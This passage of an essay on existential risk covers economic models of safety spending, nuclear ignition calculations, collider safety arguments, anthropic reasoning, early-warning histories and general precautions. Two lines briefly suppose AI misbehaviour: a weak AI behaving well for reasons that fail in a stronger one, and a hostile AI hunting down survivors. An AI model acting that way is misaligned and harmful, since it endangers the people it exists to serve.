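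One reason economists have proposed for expecting the danger to pass is that people spend more on safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) summarise this idea as "safety is a luxury" in *Existential Risk and Growth*. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, while staying alive becomes more attractive as life gets better.

In their model, technology A sets the most that a society could consume, and a planner decides what share x of that to allow. The society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. Consumption is A × x, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is:

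risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same, and lowering x reduces it. While people are poor, the planner keeps x at 1, so the risk rises with technology. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption by lowering x, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. It can happen even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

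Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate an example that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between the superpowers first became possible. In it, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from now on. They chose some of the inputs to produce these dates, so the dates are not forecasts. To reduce the risk, the planner holds long-run consumption growth to 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%. The share of possible consumption that people enjoy therefore halves about every 58 years.

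The hopeful result depends on three assumptions:

- Extra consumption loses its value quickly. When consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar has to fall by more than half. If it falls by half or less, the risk doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain eventually. Many economists' estimates do satisfy this condition.
- Safety spending can keep up with technology. In the simulation, a society that doubled its technology but held its consumption steady would halve its risk. If no amount of spending could keep up, people could survive only by giving up consumption altogether.
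- A single planner chooses the best policy for everyone.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, because it treated consumption as the source of danger, although AI and engineered viruses are dangerous because of the technology itself. The newer model largely resolves this problem by letting technology raise the risk directly. But Thorstad also objected that countries will leave safety to one another and that politicians will plan no further ahead than the next election, and the newer model doesn't address this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their results.

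Rivalry may be an even bigger problem. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the earlier version, points out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The United States was the richest country in the world when it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Its wealth paid for them, although it also made its citizens' lives more valuable.

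### What people actually spend

People do pay to protect themselves. Jones notes that the American economy lost nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic because people and governments limited activity, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. That sacrifice was large, but much smaller than the usual value of a life would suggest. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) had earlier calculated that avoiding a death rate of 0.44% would have been worth 28% of a year's output. The comparison is rough, because lost output is a poor measure of what people would have paid, and much of the sacrifice directly protected the people who made it.

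Governments spend far less on dangers that have not yet arrived than on those that have. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. After Covid-19, one new law added only about $2 billion to prevent future pandemics, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from a larger bill. These sums are small next to the $32 billion a year that a modest cut in the risk of another Covid-19 would justify. Nearly everyone in Congress had just lived through a pandemic, so they must have known about the danger.

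Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or little more than one cent per person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and much of the work that also prevents smaller disasters. They add that three centuries ago people hardly had the idea that humanity might destroy itself, and apparently spent nothing to prevent it. Spending has therefore risen with both wealth and awareness, as their model predicts, but this doesn't show which of the two caused the rise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also finds that models in which societies put more weight on safety over time seem consistent with the data.

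There is some evidence for the impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe. The economist Joel Slemrod (1986) found that Americans tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock, a group of scientists' public judgement of the danger of nuclear war, stood closer to midnight. This is only a correlation over a few decades, and many other things affect saving. Saving less for retirement is also different from refusing to pay for prevention, and people can save less while demanding prevention. In June 1982, with the clock at four minutes to midnight, about a million people gathered in New York to call for an end to the nuclear arms race.

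## Dangers misjudged, noticed late or never foreseen

People will only pay to prevent a danger that somebody has recognised, and the money may do no good if they have misunderstood how the danger works. They usually get a chance to correct such mistakes. Engineers, for example, learned to build safer boilers largely because so many exploded. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error can't work for a danger that could end humanity, because there is no second attempt. He added that people's attitudes and institutions developed in response to repeated disasters, such as epidemics and wars, and may not suit one that can happen only once.

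People can learn from near misses when a disaster can start and then stop, and when somebody notices. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. An engineered virus that spread for months before it made anyone ill would give no such warning.

Smaller disasters help people judge the risk of a large one when both work in the same way. Bostrom accepts that small asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones happen. An asteroid about 60 m wide hits the Earth roughly once every 5,000 years, and one over 1 km wide roughly once every 600,000 years. Extending that trend to 10 km gives one impact every 30 million years, but the usual estimate is one every 100 to 200 million years, so the trend is only a rough guide. Most of the dangers that worried Bostrom have no such smaller versions. A weak AI may behave well for reasons that would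 not apply to a much stronger one.

Experiments help when people can shrink or contain the danger, as biologists did with recombinant DNA. When a danger is too great to test, people can still try to calculate what would happen, provided they have thought of it. Nuclear physicists twice relied on calculations about fusion when lives were at stake, and were right the first time but wrong the second.

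### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). The bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Physicists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

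Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusion heats the nuclei, the nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it away through the transparent air. Where the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, such as assuming that nitrogen fuses very readily. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the worst one. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. The Trinity test in July 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere, and Weaver and Wood (1979) later calculated that no nuclear explosion could. The oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

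The physicists were less certain in the 1940s. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that their written analysis admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that it turned out slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theorists, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept a risk equivalent to this many deaths among the people then alive:

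2.3 billion × 3 in a million ≈ 7,000

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that its designers expected an explosion of five or six megatons and got fifteen. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little. But fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, producing more tritium and neutrons. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. It made Rongelap Atoll uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*.

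The ignition problem was in one respect easier than predicting Castle Bravo's yield. The physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could overestimate the danger whenever they were in doubt. But overestimating the known reactions doesn't protect against a reaction that nobody has thought to include, which was the mistake made with Castle Bravo in 1954. A similar omission in 1945 could have led the physicists to underestimate the danger.

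### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Suppose that experts calculate a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability if their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, those two chances multiply to one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, so nearly all of the total risk comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

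One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The underlying theory can also be flawed. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm.

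An estimate of one in a billion can be too low by much more than it can be too high, which answers the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to themselves: even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the experts' figure should stand, the probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

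The hardest number to choose is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Finding a flaw only takes people back to the probability they gave the catastrophe before they heard the argument, which was usually low because most stories about the end of the world are far-fetched. The formula is a good reason to distrust a figure of one in a billion, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

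Particle colliders gave this problem practical importance. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group concluded from such evidence that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million.

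Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000. These are upper limits and not estimates, so the true figure could be zero, but Kent's point was that limits this loose should not have reassured anyone by themselves. The first group had also written that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. At the highest yearly risk its limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be:

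1 − e^(−500 million × 2 in a billion) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

The second group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent objected. Kent recommends that people agree on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it join the debate. Astronomers had such a rule for asteroids, and it worked well in 2025.

A safety case is less likely to have a fatal flaw if it rests on several independent arguments. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly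 to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each of the three arguments had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million, though arguments about the same physics are never entirely independent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of an error in such a figure is far greater than the figure itself.

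### What people can learn from having survived

The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw that nobody corrected until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival does not by itself show that such collisions are safe, because nobody would be here to notice if they had destroyed it. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

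Suppose that the laws of physics are either safe or dangerous, and that both seem equally likely at first. Under safe laws, 990 out of every 1,000 inhabited planets survive until now. Under dangerous laws, only 10 do. Everyone who looks around finds that their own planet has survived, whichever laws are true. There are two ways to reason from this:

- The Earth had a 99% chance of surviving under safe laws and a 1% chance under dangerous ones. Its survival therefore raises the probability of safe laws from 50% to 99%.
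- Somebody was bound to find their own planet intact under either set of laws. The observation therefore shows nothing, and the probability stays at 50%.

Bostrom warned in 2002 that a long record of survival may give us no reason to expect that we will keep surviving, which is close to the second way of reasoning. Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this kind of survival does not bias estimates of risk. A common thought experiment supports his view. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if he had died.

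Philosophers have not settled this, but people can often avoid the problem by using evidence they could have seen whether the risk was high or low. Small asteroids, for example, leave craters and survivors. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before many had been lost. The Earth formed fairly late, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, a tighter limit than the flawed one. The limit on natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from humanity's long survival also depends on how this dispute is resolved.

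### The record of early warnings

People also misjudge dangers that kill slowly and in ordinary ways. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* examines fourteen hazards, including asbestos. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. The agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on somebody in particular, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign to anyone.

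A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), covers leaded petrol. In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An expert committee found no good reason for a ban but asked for more research as sales grew. The government left most of that research to the industry, and for four decades the leading authority on the subject was a scientist paid by the manufacturers.

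Independent scientists eventually showed how much harm the lead was doing. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans' bodies contained about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then the United States had started to phase out leaded petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

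Henderson was right about the danger and about how people would overlook it. But in 1925 nobody could prove that small doses did lasting harm, and the companies with the most money for research had less reason than anyone to find out.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume covered only hazards for which somebody gave a warning and governments acted too late or not at all. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, therefore searched for cases that somebody had called a false alarm or an example of over-regulation. They found 88, mostly in a few books and articles by critics of regulation, and checked them against scientific reviews:

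| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science was not settled | 32 |
| Governments had never regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include acid rain, ozone loss and global warming. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if governments had acted and scientists had later become at least fairly confident that the danger did not exist.

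One of the four was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the 1918 strain, and one died. The outbreak fitted three popular theories about when the next pandemic would come. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but some people died or fell ill because of the programme. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed this. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on the evidence available, since waiting might have left too little time to vaccinate everyone.

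Among the 28 real risks and four false alarms, one case in eight was false, so the figure of four out of 88, or under 5%, is misleading. The review also measured how often governments regulate a danger that doesn't exist, not how often warnings are wrong. It lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism among the eleven unregulated cases, but large studies have found no link, so a count of wrong warnings should include it.

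The classification criteria are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm, for example because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. The review counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the American food regulator considers it safe in ordinary amounts. Cox has a point, but a selection bias in the opposite direction is probably at least as important. The cases came mostly from people looking for examples of excessive caution, yet about a third turned out to be real dangers.

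Olson and Rejeski (2018) misreport the result in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*. They say the agency found that 84 of 88 slow-moving problems were clear policy failures, in which governments ignored years of warnings. The 84 were actually alleged false alarms that did not meet the definition of a false alarm. They include the vaccine scare, in which health agencies were right to keep recommending the vaccine.

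Neither a list of disasters nor a list of false alarms can show how often warnings work. Suppose that people receive 400 warnings, of which 100 concern real dangers, and that they avert 80 of those dangers while the other 20 become disasters. A historian who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning before each one and may conclude that warnings never work, while a historian who studies only the averted dangers will conclude that they always do. A critic of regulation can cite the 300 false warnings. Taken together, the cases show that people averted 80% of the real dangers and that a new warning has a 25% chance of being true. To find such figures, researchers would have to record every warning when it was made, then check later whether the danger was real and whether people averted it.

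### Dangers nobody has named

Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly end includes "something unforeseen", which he ranked below nuclear war and engineered diseases but above natural diseases and asteroids. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives unforeseen human-made risks a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, the same as engineered pandemics and more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war or climate change. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also seem to have allowed for other causes. They put extinction from all causes at 1%, but their median forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases add up to less than 0.5%. The medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes, so the difference is only weak evidence that they did.

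No theory exists for calculating the risk from unforeseen dangers. The best argument for a high estimate is historical. The two risks Ord rates highest, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technologies that hardly anyone in 1920 could have assessed. A careful list of dangers from that year would have missed most of what worries people now, and today's list may be just as incomplete.

But a danger that is unknown today will take people by surprise only if it stays unrecognised until it is too late. Scientists assessed the risks of mirror life at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to create it, and far more people look for such dangers now than in 1920. On the other hand, companies sold CFCs for decades before anybody suspected that the chemicals were harmful. Ord's 1 in 30 is a reasonable guess, but an estimate of 1 in 300 would be hard to refute.

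### Preparing for a threat without knowing what it is

Some precautions work against many dangers, so people don't need to know which one is coming. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008, keeps spare copies of the world's crop seeds in an Arctic mountain. It wasn't built with the Syrian civil war in mind, but the first withdrawal came in 2015, after that war had cut scientists off from a major seed collection near Aleppo.

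Food stores would help in the same way. The world's grain reserves would last less than four months at normal rates of use, and China holds about half of them. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce propose foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees and edible bacteria that live on natural gas. People could grow these whether an asteroid, a volcano or something unexpected had darkened the sky.

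General measures can reduce the risk of extinction as much as specific ones, even if they help in only some cases. Suppose food reserves would halve the chance of extinction in scenarios that make up a quarter of the total risk from known and unknown dangers. They would then cut the total risk by 12.5%, whereas a perfect defence against one danger that made up 5% of the total would remove only that 5%. These figures are invented, and a quarter may well be too high, because stored food can't stop a hostile AI from hunting down survivors and runs out if the planet stays uninhabitable.

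Refuges have a narrower use. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that purpose-built shelters would probably add little, because they make a difference only if a disaster kills nearly everyone outside, spares the people inside and leaves them a world they can live in. Submarines, remote islands and isolated peoples already provide some of that protection. A refuge would be most useful against a disease, if people were already inside when it began to spread.

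Monitoring can reveal unknown dangers, as routine measurements in Antarctica revealed the ozone hole. Wastewater monitoring could do the same for a new disease if laboratories look for any genetic sequence that is spreading quickly, whether or not they recognise it. Such a system will sometimes raise false alarms, and somebody has to be ready to act when it finds a real danger. It only helps if the danger develops slowly enough for people to respond, so it would be no help against a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth at once.
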